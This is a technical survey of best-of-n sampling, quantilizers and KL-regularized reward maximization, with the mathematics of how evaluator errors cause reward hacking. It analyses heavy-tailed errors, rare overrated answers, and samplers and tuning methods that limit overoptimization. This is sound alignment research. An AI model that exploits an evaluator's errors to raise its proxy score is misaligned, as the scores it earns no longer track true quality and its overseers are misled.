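In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that limits this risk, called a quantilizer. It ranks the generator's possible answers by score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples one of these in proportion to its original probability. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. So for any harm that is never negative, whether or not anyone can measure it, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a single answer from the generator, or 100 times when q = 1/100.

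Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q. The expected harm from the returned answer cannot exceed the expected total harm from all n draws, which is n times the expected harm from one. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 1/100 therefore have the same worst-case bound, but the quantilizer always returns an answer from the top 1%, while best-of-100 fails to draw one about 37% of the time.

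A wrapper can imitate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 answers and choosing at random among the 100 that score highest. A bad answer that turns up on average once in 10,000 draws then has at most a 1% chance of being chosen, compared with 63% if the wrapper always takes the top scorer. But the wrapper also often passes over the top scorer when it really is the best answer.

Critics of the idea ask which base distribution to use and where to set the threshold. Choosing the distribution is hard for an agent that selects among all sequences of actions, because the few random sequences that score well might mostly be harmful. A language model is a more natural base, since its ordinary output is often acceptable. But the guarantee is only as good as that output, and someone still has to choose q without knowing how much harm the outputs would actually do.

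### Searches that leave the base distribution faster

The np bound applies to draws of complete answers. A search that selects at every step can move much further from the base distribution for the same amount of generated text. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each step the generator has a one-in-four chance of writing something subtly wrong that the evaluator scores above a correct step. The generator makes all ten mistakes in about one in a million answers. Best-of-4 writes 40 steps and returns such an answer at most four times in a million. A step-by-step search that writes four candidates for each step and keeps the highest-scoring one also writes 40 steps, but it returns an answer with all ten mistakes about 2% of the time, nearly 6,000 times as often.

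Training on selected answers has a similar effect over a longer period. If a fault appears once in a million answers and the evaluator always gives it the top score, best-of-100 returns it about once in 10,000 times. If developers then train the generator to reproduce what the search returns and search again, the rate rises to about 1%, and after a third round it reaches 63%. The np bound holds in each round, but p is a hundred times larger in the second round than in the first.

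If the grader argument is right, experiments should show that harm from the evaluator's errors grows with the search budget and, at a given budget, is greater for searches that can move further from the base distribution. We can't predict from the bound the budget at which average quality starts to fall, because a larger search also finds more answers that deserve their high scores. If true quality kept rising at very large budgets, that would suggest that the generator almost never produces badly overrated answers, or that the evaluator makes few serious errors on the generator's answers.

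## The mathematics of best-of-n sampling

The np bound limits how often best-of-n can return a given kind of answer, whatever the evaluator. If we also assume that no two answers get the same score and that each answer is very unlikely, we can calculate exactly how often best-of-n returns each one. This allows a comparison with the reinforcement learning that developers use to train language models on human preferences. Under some conditions, the two methods give nearly the same distribution of answers.

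### The rank of the selected answer

Different evaluators use different scales, so it helps to replace each score with a rank. Let an answer's rank u be the probability that a fresh draw from the generator scores no higher than that answer. An answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the generator writes. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, since 10% of draws fall in the top 10%, 20% in the top 20%, and so on.

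The answer that best-of-n returns has a rank of u or less only if all n draws do. For independent draws the probability of that is uⁿ, and its derivative is the probability density of the selected answer's rank:

f(u) = n·u^(n−1)

With n = 4, the selected answer comes from the top half of the generator's output 94% of the time and from the top tenth 34% of the time. Its mean rank is

∫₀¹ u·n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1)

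The mean rank, n/(n + 1), is also the win rate, the probability that the selected answer scores higher than a fresh one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an intuitive reason for the formula. If n + 1 answers are drawn, with n going to best-of-n and one to its opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the highest scorer, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

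### KL divergence from the base distribution

Best-of-n multiplies the base probability of an answer with rank u by n·u^(n−1). The multiplier is n for the top-ranked answer and close to zero for the worst ones. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier under the density f(u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n−1)·(−1/n) = ln n − (n−1)/n

| Draws (n) | Mean rank | KL divergence (nats) |
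|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 |

Going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the mean rank by less than 0.01 but adds 2.3 nats. At that point, more draws can barely improve the answer's rank under the evaluator, but they still change the distribution of answers.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound when the generator has a finite number of possible answers, as any language model with a length limit does. Many papers have treated the formula as exact. Suppose a generator always writes the same answer. Best-of-100 returns that answer too, so the KL divergence is zero, but the formula gives 3.62 nats.

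The formula goes wrong because it treats ranks as continuous. An answer with a sizeable probability occupies an interval of the rank scale, from a to b, where b − a is its base probability. Best-of-n returns that answer when the highest of n random points on the scale falls in the interval, which happens with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The formula also counts the shift in probability from the lower end of the interval towards the upper end, even though every point in the interval represents the same text.

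Beirami and colleagues use the example of a generator with two equally likely answers. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. At n = 4, the true value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64.

The error is small when repeats are rare. If no answer has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For 100 draws, when the most likely answer has a probability of one in a million, the error is at most about 0.02 nats. Long free-text answers often repeat this rarely, but short factual ones may not. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as a request for the capital of France, the formula was clearly too high at about 20 draws. Published graphs that use the formula may overstate how far best-of-n moves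 from the base distribution, but they don't understate it.

### Reward maximization with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then adjust the generator's weights so that it writes answers with higher scores. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator, because a model that moves too far may lose abilities that the reward model does not measure. This objective is called KL-regularized reward maximization. Write p for the base distribution, π for the new one and r(y) for the score of answer y. Developers want the π that maximizes

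E_π[r(y)] − (1/λ)·KL(π‖p)

A larger λ means a weaker penalty. To find the solution, define a candidate distribution q by multiplying each base probability by exp(λ·r(y)) and dividing by whatever number Z makes the results add up to 1:

q(y) = p(y)·exp(λ·r(y)) / Z

Taking logarithms gives λ·r(y) = ln Z + ln(q(y)/p(y)). Now multiply the objective by λ, which does not change where its maximum lies, and substitute this expression for λ·r(y). The terms containing p cancel, leaving

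λ·E_π[r(y)] − KL(π‖p) = ln Z − KL(π‖q)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if its two distributions are the same, so the maximum is reached only at π = q. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) obtains the same family of solutions when the KL divergence has a fixed limit instead of a penalty, with λ set so that the divergence equals the limit.

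In this exponential form, each extra point of score multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^λ. Sampling exactly from this distribution is hard because the correct probability of the next token depends on a sum over every possible continuation (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Reinforcement learning approximates the distribution by changing the generator's weights. Best-of-n would be a convenient substitute for that training if its distribution were close enough to the exponential form.

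### Ranks and sizes of scores

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If the highest score among the candidates rose from 0.88 to 880, best-of-n would return the same answer. The exponential form also uses the sizes of the scores, and it has no limit on how much it can raise an answer's probability.

Suppose one answer in a million scores 20 and every other answer scores 0. With λ = 1, the exponential form gives the rare answer a probability of 99.8%, because the KL penalty for concentrating on it is only about 13.8, less than the 20 points gained. By the np bound, best-of-100 returns this answer at most once in 10,000 times, so it protects much better against the answer if the score of 20 is a mistake. An actual training run can reinforce the answer only after sampling it, so it may miss one this rare.

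The two methods are much closer when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that each answer's score equals its rank. The exponential form has the same KL divergence as best-of-4 when λ is about 4.92. Its mean rank is then about 0.804, compared with 0.800 for best-of-4. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the base probability of an answer.

| Rank of the answer | Best-of-4 | Exponential form at equal KL |
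|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 2.05 | 1.85 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.95 |

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) extends this comparison to every n by finding the distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. Since the win rate is the mean rank, this is the problem just solved, with rank in place of reward. The solution is the base distribution multiplied by exp(c·u) and renormalized, for some constant c. Best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below this optimum, and the gap is largest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows. The proof assumes that scores are continuous and that no two answers have the same score.

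Gui and colleagues prefer win rate to average score because the average has no fixed meaning when a reward model learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. The comparisons record only which answer people preferred, so any rescaling of the scores that keeps their order fits the data equally well. This argument is weaker for an evaluator whose score estimates the probability that a solution is correct, because that score has a fixed meaning.

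If the sizes of the scores matter, best-of-n can be far from optimal. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers, where the rarest has by far the highest score. The results below are for n = 4, with λ set to about 2.98 to make the KL divergences equal.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Mean score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.016 | 0.164 | 0.820 | | |
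| Base probability | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.086 | 50% |
| Best-of-4 | 32% | 50% | 19% | 0.239 | 72% |
| Exponential form | 47% | 19% | 34% | 0.318 | 67% |

Best-of-4 often returns B, which scores only slightly higher than the common answer A. The exponential form returns C more often, but it also returns A more often. Each method does better by its own standard, so a claim that best-of-n is "near-optimal" must name the standard. In this example best-of-n does not get close to the best trade-off between mean score and KL divergence until n is about 50.

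### Equivalence for long answers

Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n and the exponential form become equivalent as answers get longer, even when the sizes of scores matter. They made the strong assumptions that the generator draws each token independently from the same distribution and that an answer's score is the sum of separate scores for its tokens. The score therefore depends only on how often each token appears. For an answer of m tokens, the theorem sets n = exp(m·δ), where δ is the KL budget per token. As m grows, the mix of tokens in the answers that best-of-n returns approaches the mix under the exponential form, and the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by m, goes to zero.

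The required number of draws rises very fast with answer length. With δ = 0.1, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 draws and a 1,000-token answer needs more than 10⁴³. Dividing by length also weakens the conclusion, because the total divergence between the two distributions could still grow, only more slowly than m.

Yang and colleagues also ran simulations at practical budgets. With randomly chosen probabilities and scores over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two methods' distributions stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. These results suggest that the two methods are often close even at such budgets, though a real reward model's scores may be much more lopsided than random ones.

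No language model draws its tokens independently. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) make the more realistic assumption that each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The score must still be a sum of local contributions, each depending on two neighbouring stretches of text. Under these conditions, they prove the same per-token equivalence, again with n = exp(m·δ).

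So the result holds even when the generator has memory, but it still depends on the assumption about the evaluator. That assumption suits a penalty for repeated phrases, which a program can add up as it reads, but not a judgement of whether a proof is correct, because one wrong sign can invalidate a long proof that is otherwise correct.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also found the exact condition under which the two distributions coincide for a single output. Best-of-n multiplies a base probability by n·u^(n−1) and the exponential form multiplies it by exp(λ·r)/Z. Setting these equal and solving for the score gives

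r = b + ((n−1)/λ)·ln u

where b is the highest possible score. Scores must therefore have a ceiling, and the share of answers that fall at least a distance x below it must shrink exponentially with x. Exact equality also requires continuous outputs. For a generator with d equally likely outputs and scores that follow this formula, the divergence between the two methods shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d². Nothing in the training of a reward model makes its scores follow this pattern, so exact agreement would be a coincidence.

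### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, a small change to the wrapper, gives a guarantee that requires no assumptions about tokens or local scores. It draws n answers as usual but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ·r). When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely to be picked, so the result is an ordinary draw from the generator. As λ goes to infinity, the rule becomes best-of-n.

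In the worked example above, where the highest-scoring candidate was wrong, soft best-of-n with λ = 10 picks that wrong answer 65% of the time. It returns the correct answer, 14, about 35% of the time, mostly by picking the candidate that scored 0.81.

If λ stays fixed while n grows, soft best-of-n converges to the exponential form. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between them shrinks at a rate of O(1/n), meaning at least as fast as some constant divided by n, and that no faster rate holds in general. The proof assumes a finite set of possible answers and independent draws. If scores also lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most

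(1/n)·sinh²(λ/2)

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. For large λ this is about e^λ/(4n). With λ = 5 the limit is about 0.37 nats at 100 draws and 0.04 at 1,000. With λ = 10 it is 5.5 nats even at 1,000 draws, which is too loose to be useful.

These are worst cases. If scores are spread evenly and λ = 5, a more detailed version of the bound gives about 0.015 nats at 100 draws. The mean score also converges to that of the exponential form at a rate of O(1/n), and in this evenly spread case it is at most about 4% lower at 100 draws.

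Large values of λ require many draws because the np bound also holds for soft best-of-n. When the exponential form raises some answer's probability much more than n-fold, n draws are too few to approximate it. Plain best-of-n corresponds to an infinite λ, which makes the guarantee's bound infinite. It therefore has no comparable guarantee and can be far from the exponential form in cases like the three-answer example.

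### Best-of-Poisson and a threshold rule

Soft best-of-n has two settings to choose, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule with only one, called best-of-Poisson. The wrapper picks a random whole number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, draws k + 1 answers and returns the one with the highest score. Averaging the densities for the different numbers of draws gives the density of the selected rank:

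f(u) = (1 + μu)·exp(μ(u−1))

This contains the factor exp(μu), which has the exponential form, and the factor 1 + μu, which changes more slowly. Khalaf and colleagues found that, at the same mean score, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson exceeds that of the exponential form by at most 0.007 nats for every value of μ. They assume that scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Converting scores to ranks makes them uniform but discards their sizes, so best-of-Poisson approximates the exponential form for ranks and not for the original scores.

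Beirami and colleagues also analyse a rule that draws answers one at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of the generator's answers reach the threshold, the rule takes 1/w draws on average and has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a KL divergence of ln(1/w). Its answers have the same distribution as those of an ideal quantilizer that keeps the top fraction w.

The next table sets each method to a mean rank of 0.800, again assuming that scores are uniform.

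| Method | Average number of draws | KL divergence (nats) | Largest increase in an answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the top 40% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.5-fold |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 4-fold |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ ≈ 3.67 | 4.7 | 0.62 | 4.7-fold |
| Exponential form, λ ≈ 4.80 | Depends on how one samples it | 0.62 | 4.8-fold |

The methods with the lowest KL divergence allow the largest increase in a single answer's probability. KL divergence is an average, so a large increase for a few answers adds little to it. Someone who wants to preserve the generator's general behaviour has reason to prefer best-of-n or best-of-Poisson, while the threshold rule may suit someone who mainly fears a rare, very harmful answer. The threshold rule also takes the fewest draws on average, though an unlucky run can take many, and it requires knowing in advance which score marks the top 40% for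 the problem.

KL divergence is also only a rough guide to changes that people would notice. Gui and colleagues compared best-of-n with several ways of training a model on preferences, using dialogue data from Anthropic. The trained models' answers differed widely in length, but their estimated KL divergences did not reflect these differences. Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate while changing length little. Best-of-n also doesn't need to estimate a KL penalty, so it avoids a problem in training, where an optimizer can exploit errors in that estimate.

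### The missing link to true reward

In all these results, "reward" means the score the program uses. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, point out that the analyses by Yang and colleagues and by Beirami and colleagues don't account for any gap between this proxy reward and the true reward. Best-of-n can therefore be almost optimal at raising the proxy reward and still be poor at raising the true reward.

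KL divergence limits how far the average true reward can move. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, then by a standard inequality its average can change by at most the square root of KL/2. This allows a change of up to 0.56 at n = 4 and 0.96 at n = 16. At n = 100 the bound exceeds 1, so it imposes no limit. The inequality applies equally to gains and losses, and predicting which will happen requires knowing the average true quality of answers at each proxy rank. Overoptimization theorems add assumptions about this relationship between proxy rank and true quality.

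Best-of-4 sampling can use an evaluator that ranks answers perfectly by true quality, one that gives each possible answer an arbitrary fixed score, or one that ranks answers in exactly the wrong order. With each, the selected answer has a mean proxy rank of 0.800 and the KL divergence is 0.64 nats. But the selected answer's mean rank by true quality is 0.8 with the perfect evaluator, about 0.5 with the arbitrary one and 0.2 with the reversed one.

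## Theoretical results on when selection lowers true quality

Drawing more candidates improves the returned answer as long as true quality keeps rising along the evaluator's ranking. Let g(u) be the average true quality of answers with proxy rank u. Best-of-n gives rank u the density n·u^(n−1), so the expected quality of the answer it returns is

Q(n) = ∫₀¹ g(u)·n·u^(n−1) du

As n grows, this density concentrates near u = 1, and Q(n) approaches the average quality at the top of the ranking. If g increases throughout, every extra draw raises Q, but if g decreases near the top, Q eventually falls even though the winner's score keeps rising. The theoretical questions are therefore which evaluator errors make g fall and what developers can guarantee when they don't know g.

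### The optimizer's curse with normal errors

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bid tends to exceed the item's value. But overestimating an output's quality does not by itself lower that quality.

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Given a score s, quality and error are interchangeable and add up to s, so each averages s/2. On average, half of the highest score is therefore error, however many answers the search chooses from.

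| Draws (n) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The overestimate grows from about 1.1 to 2.3, but true quality rises too. The errors only make the search less efficient, so 1,000 draws with this evaluator do about as well as 50 to 60 draws with a perfect one.

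Halving every score would remove the overestimate, but the same answer would still win. A correction changes the winner only if the evaluator is more reliable for some answers than for others. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for short answers and 2 for long ones. The average quality at score s is then 0.8s for short answers and 0.2s for long ones. Best-of-n would choose a long answer that scores 4 over a short one that scores 2, even though the long answer has an expected quality of 0.8 and the short one 1.6.

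### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution has heavy tails if very large errors are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. To see their effect, suppose half of the generator's answers are correct, and the evaluator's score is 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a random error. With standard normal errors, an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly correct, because a correct answer needs an error of 9 to reach that score, while a wrong one needs an error of 11, which is hundreds of millions of times rarer.

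Now let the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which exceeds 10 about 3% of the time. An error of 9 is only about 1.5 times as likely as an error of 11, so a score of 10 says little about whether the answer is correct. The probability of correctness at score s is

1/2 + s/(s² + 2)

The probability that an answer is correct peaks at 85% for a score of about 1.4, then falls to 60% at a score of 10 and 51% at 100. The table shows how often best-of-n returns a correct answer.

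| Draws (n) | Normal errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 91% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 69% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 53% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

If the evaluator's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a search with 1,000 draws is hardly better than no search. The search selects the answer with the largest error, which is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback can still end in reward hacking when the difference between the proxy and true rewards is heavy-tailed. To see why, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t² for every t above 1, which makes the average score 2. Answers that score above 10,000 are then one in 100 million. Moving 1% of the generator's probability onto them raises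 the average to about 202, with a KL divergence of only about 0.13 nats, a fifth of that for best-of-4. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, raising the average by 200 would take about 195 nats. Heavy tails therefore let a system greatly increase its proxy reward with little KL divergence, and if the extreme scores come from errors, true quality doesn't improve.

Squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 would stop a few extreme scores from dominating an average, but it would not help best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

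### A rare answer that outscores everything

Quality can also fall when the evaluator is perfect on almost every answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the evaluator ranks all the others correctly. Let the quality of those others be spread evenly from 0 to 1. If none of the n draws is the worthless kind, the winner's expected quality is n/(n + 1). If any draw is, the wrapper returns it and the quality is 0. With p for the share of worthless answers,

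Q(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ · n/(n + 1)

| Draws (n) | Chance of returning the worthless answer | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

This is the worst case that the np bound allows. Quality peaks at roughly n = 1/√p, which is about 31 draws here and would be about 1,000 if each draw had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the worthless answer. The peak comes long before the worthless answer is likely to appear, because the first few dozen draws bring most of the possible gain and later ones add too little to offset the growing risk. Beyond about 700 draws, the search does worse than a single draw.

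Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. A random sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing none of the worthless ones.

### What a small average error can guarantee

Developers rarely know whether their evaluator's errors are normal, heavy-tailed or concentrated in a few strange answers. Huang and colleagues therefore assume only that the scores' mean squared error over answers from the base distribution, ε², is known. They then ask how far a selection rule's true reward might fall below the true reward of an ideal distribution of answers, π*.

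The result depends on a coverage coefficient C, the average of π*(y)/p(y) over answers y drawn from π*, where p is the generator's base distribution. A large C means that p covers π* poorly. For example, if 5% of the generator's answers are correct and π* keeps only those, in their original proportions, then C = 1/0.05 = 20.

By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the evaluator's average absolute error on answers from π* is at most √(C·ε²). Huang and colleagues proved that this much uncertainty is largely unavoidable. For any selection rule and any C from 16 up to the largest value the generator allows, they can construct a true reward and an evaluator for which the rule falls short of π* by at least

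¼·√(C·ε²)

With C = 20 and ε² = 0.001, that is about 0.035. More draws cannot remove this limit, because the evaluator's scores do not contain enough information to tell the possible true rewards apart.

For best-of-n, they proved an upper limit on the shortfall. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough relative to C, it is

R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks as n grows, since more draws are more likely to include an answer as good as those in π*. The second grows because best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by up to n, and so can concentrate on the answers where the evaluator is most wrong. With ε² = 0.001, the second term is about 0.32 at 100 draws and 1.0 at 1,000. Past some value of n, it grows faster than the first term shrinks.

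Even with the best choice of n, this guarantee is weaker than the best one possible. Its bound on the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the unavoidable shortfall is proportional to ε. Making ε ten times smaller would shrink the unavoidable shortfall tenfold but the best-of-n bound only about 4.6-fold. Huang and colleagues showed with matching examples that a better proof could not close this gap. In best-of-n, n controls both how many answers the wrapper chooses from and how strongly it selects among them, so developers who want a larger pool have to accept stronger selection.

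These are worst-case results, so a growing upper limit doesn't mean that quality falls for a particular evaluator. In the example with the worthless answer, the evaluator's mean squared error is 0.001 if it gives that answer a score of 1. Another evaluator could have the same mean squared error by adding a small random error to every score, spread evenly between about −0.055 and 0.055. At 1,000 draws, the expected quality of the returned answer is about 0.99 with this second evaluator and about 0.37 with the first, because the second makes no large errors for the search to find. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their limits may be conservative.

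### A pessimistic sampler

Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule that separates the size of the pool from the strength of selection. It gives an answer with score r the weight

w = max(0, (r − λ)/β)

Developers choose β, and the program sets the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1 over the answers it has drawn. The program never selects answers that score below the cut-off. Above it, the weight rises linearly with the score, whereas the exponential form from reinforcement learning rises more and more steeply. The program then goes through a batch of answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts.

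The four candidates in the worked example above scored 0.57, 0.22, 0.81 and 0.88, and the one that scored 0.88 was wrong. With β = 0.2, the cut-off is about 0.49, and a program that kept redrawing from these four until it accepted one would return the wrong answer 49% of the time. With β = 0.05, the cut-off rises to about 0.75 and the program would return the wrong answer 68% of the time, so a smaller β means more trust in the evaluator.

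For a given β, the rule can multiply an answer's probability by no more than about R/β. Extra draws bring it closer to one fixed distribution without strengthening the selection, so its guarantee holds at every sufficiently large n. True quality can still fall somewhat as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it won't fall below that level. With the ideal β, about ε/√C, the guarantee matches the unavoidable shortfall up to a constant factor. Developers usually don't know ε or C, so in practice they have to tune β.

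In the example with the worthless answer, a β of 0.003 gives an expected quality of about 0.95 at any large budget. Best-of-n reaches 0.94 with 31 draws, so the pessimistic rule has little advantage when n is well chosen. Its benefit is that expected quality does not fall with a budget of 1,000 or 10,000 draws.

Tests by Huang and colleagues are consistent with this. They generated 20,000 answers to each problem in several datasets and simulated searches by resampling from those answers. One dataset was GSM8K, a set of elementary school mathematics problems. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to drawing a single answer, with Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the generator. The margins of error are about one percentage point.

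| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the smallest reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose with n and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had already found in experiments. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as the pessimistic sampler, even at 8,192 draws. The comparison also somewhat favours the pessimistic sampler, because it used the best β for each reward model but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

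Huang and colleagues suspect that the gap is small because these tasks mark answers only as right or wrong. In that case the ideal distribution raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and they prove that a well-tuned best-of-n is then close to optimal. They expect a larger gap under finer measures, such as whether every step of a proof is valid, but they did not test this.

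### Choosing the budget with some true scores

Khalaf and colleagues assume that developers can obtain true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a stronger model that is too expensive to use in every search. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence go on rising. For best-of-n, the threshold is where the slope of Q(n) is zero:

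∫₀¹ g(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

Their method, HedgeTune, estimates this integral from data. Developers collect answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, and convert the proxy scores to ranks. HedgeTune then searches for the n that makes the integral zero and rounds it to a whole number. For soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random but favours high scores, it keeps n fixed and looks for the λ at which rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the returned answers. At that λ, giving the evaluator's scores slightly more weight does not raise the true reward on average.

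HedgeTune needs only scores, not access to the generator's weights, and developers run it once. But such a method cannot correct for faults missing from its data. With 500 randomly chosen answers, it would have the same 61% chance of overlooking the worthless answer described above, and if it did, it would recommend far too large a budget. Since proxy scores are easy to obtain, developers could compute them for many answers and collect true scores mostly for those with the highest proxy scores.

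Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model write 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and deliberately built the fault into the proxy score. It equaled the true score except at the top of the ranking, where they reversed the relationship. This design guaranteed that true reward would rise and then fall with more draws. When the reversal affected the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from roughly 50 draws on. The experiment shows that the method can find a peak, but it doesn't measure how often evaluators have such a fault.

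In a second experiment, the evaluator's errors arose from training. Khalaf and colleagues treated an established reward model as the truth and trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate its preferences. Some of the training sets contained 25% wrong labels. They then used the small models to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In runs where true reward rose and then fell, tuning n or λ recovered the peak. In others, the small model's scores disagreed with the true reward throughout, and the best λ was zero, which ignores the evaluator. Khalaf and colleagues also report in their conference slides that tuning reduced the harm on harder question sets, MMLU Pro and GPQA, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

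*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) applies the same idea to a weighted combination of language models and reward models, with weights fitted to a small set of true or checkable scores. The combination reportedly kept improving with more samples and outperformed best-of-n. Its success depends partly on how correlated the models' errors are, because a second evaluator offers little protection if it overrates the same answers as the first.

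### Whether quality has only one peak

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that Q(n) either moves in one direction only or has a single turning point. If so, any turning point that the program finds is the only one. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any true reward that is bounded and non-negative, and the informal version in their slides likewise places no condition on the true reward. A counterexample shows that it needs one. Let average true reward depend on proxy rank as follows:

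g(u) = 1.165u − 2.122u² + 1.132u³

This function is bounded and never negative between 0 and 1. It rises to about 0.199 at rank 0.41, dips to 0.152 at rank 0.84, and climbs again to 0.175 at the top. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so

Q(n) = 1.165·n/(n+1) − 2.122·n/(n+2) + 1.132·n/(n+3)

| Draws (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0.158 | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.165 | 0.172 | 0.175 |

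True reward peaks at two draws, falls until eight and then rises past its earlier peak, so Q has two turning points. Khalaf and colleagues also claim that the slopes of g at ranks 0 and 1 determine the shape of Q. Both slopes are positive here, so by their rule Q should rise steadily.

The proof misapplies a classical result on how often an integral can change sign. That result requires the function inside the integral to be fixed, but the proof uses the true reward multiplied by a factor that changes with n.

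A weaker theorem does hold. Integrating Q(n) by parts gives g(1) − ∫₀¹ g′(u)·uⁿ du, and the slope of this expression with respect to n is

Q′(n) = ∫₀¹ g′(u)·(−ln u)·uⁿ du

The function that multiplies uⁿ is now fixed and changes sign exactly where g′ does, so the classical result applies and Q can have no more turning points than g. If true quality rises along the proxy ranking and then falls without rising again, Q has at most one peak, as Khalaf and colleagues claim.

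The correction matters in practice even though the dip in this example is small. A developer who saw true reward fall between two and eight draws might stop there and miss the later gains. A program that looks for a single point of zero slope could also settle on the bottom of the dip. The data HedgeTune uses are enough to estimate Q for every n in a chosen range, so the developer can compare the values directly.

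The theorem also allows true quality to improve steadily, as it does in the example with normal errors, so reward hacking isn't inevitable despite the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

### Assumptions that make amplification harmless

Expected quality cannot fall if the error is independent of the answer's quality and the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. Normal and uniform errors both meet the density condition. Under these two assumptions, a higher score never makes a better answer less likely relative to a worse one, so g never falls, whatever the distribution of quality, and neither does Q. Cauchy errors fail the density condition, which is why very high scores in that example were such weak evidence of quality.

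Independence between error and true quality is the harder assumption to defend for a learned evaluator. A reward model's errors come from features of the text, such as length or a confident tone, and those features may be connected to quality. Dependence does harm when large overestimates are concentrated in poor answers, as with the worthless answer that got the top score. An evaluator that exaggerates how good the best answers are would still rank them correctly.

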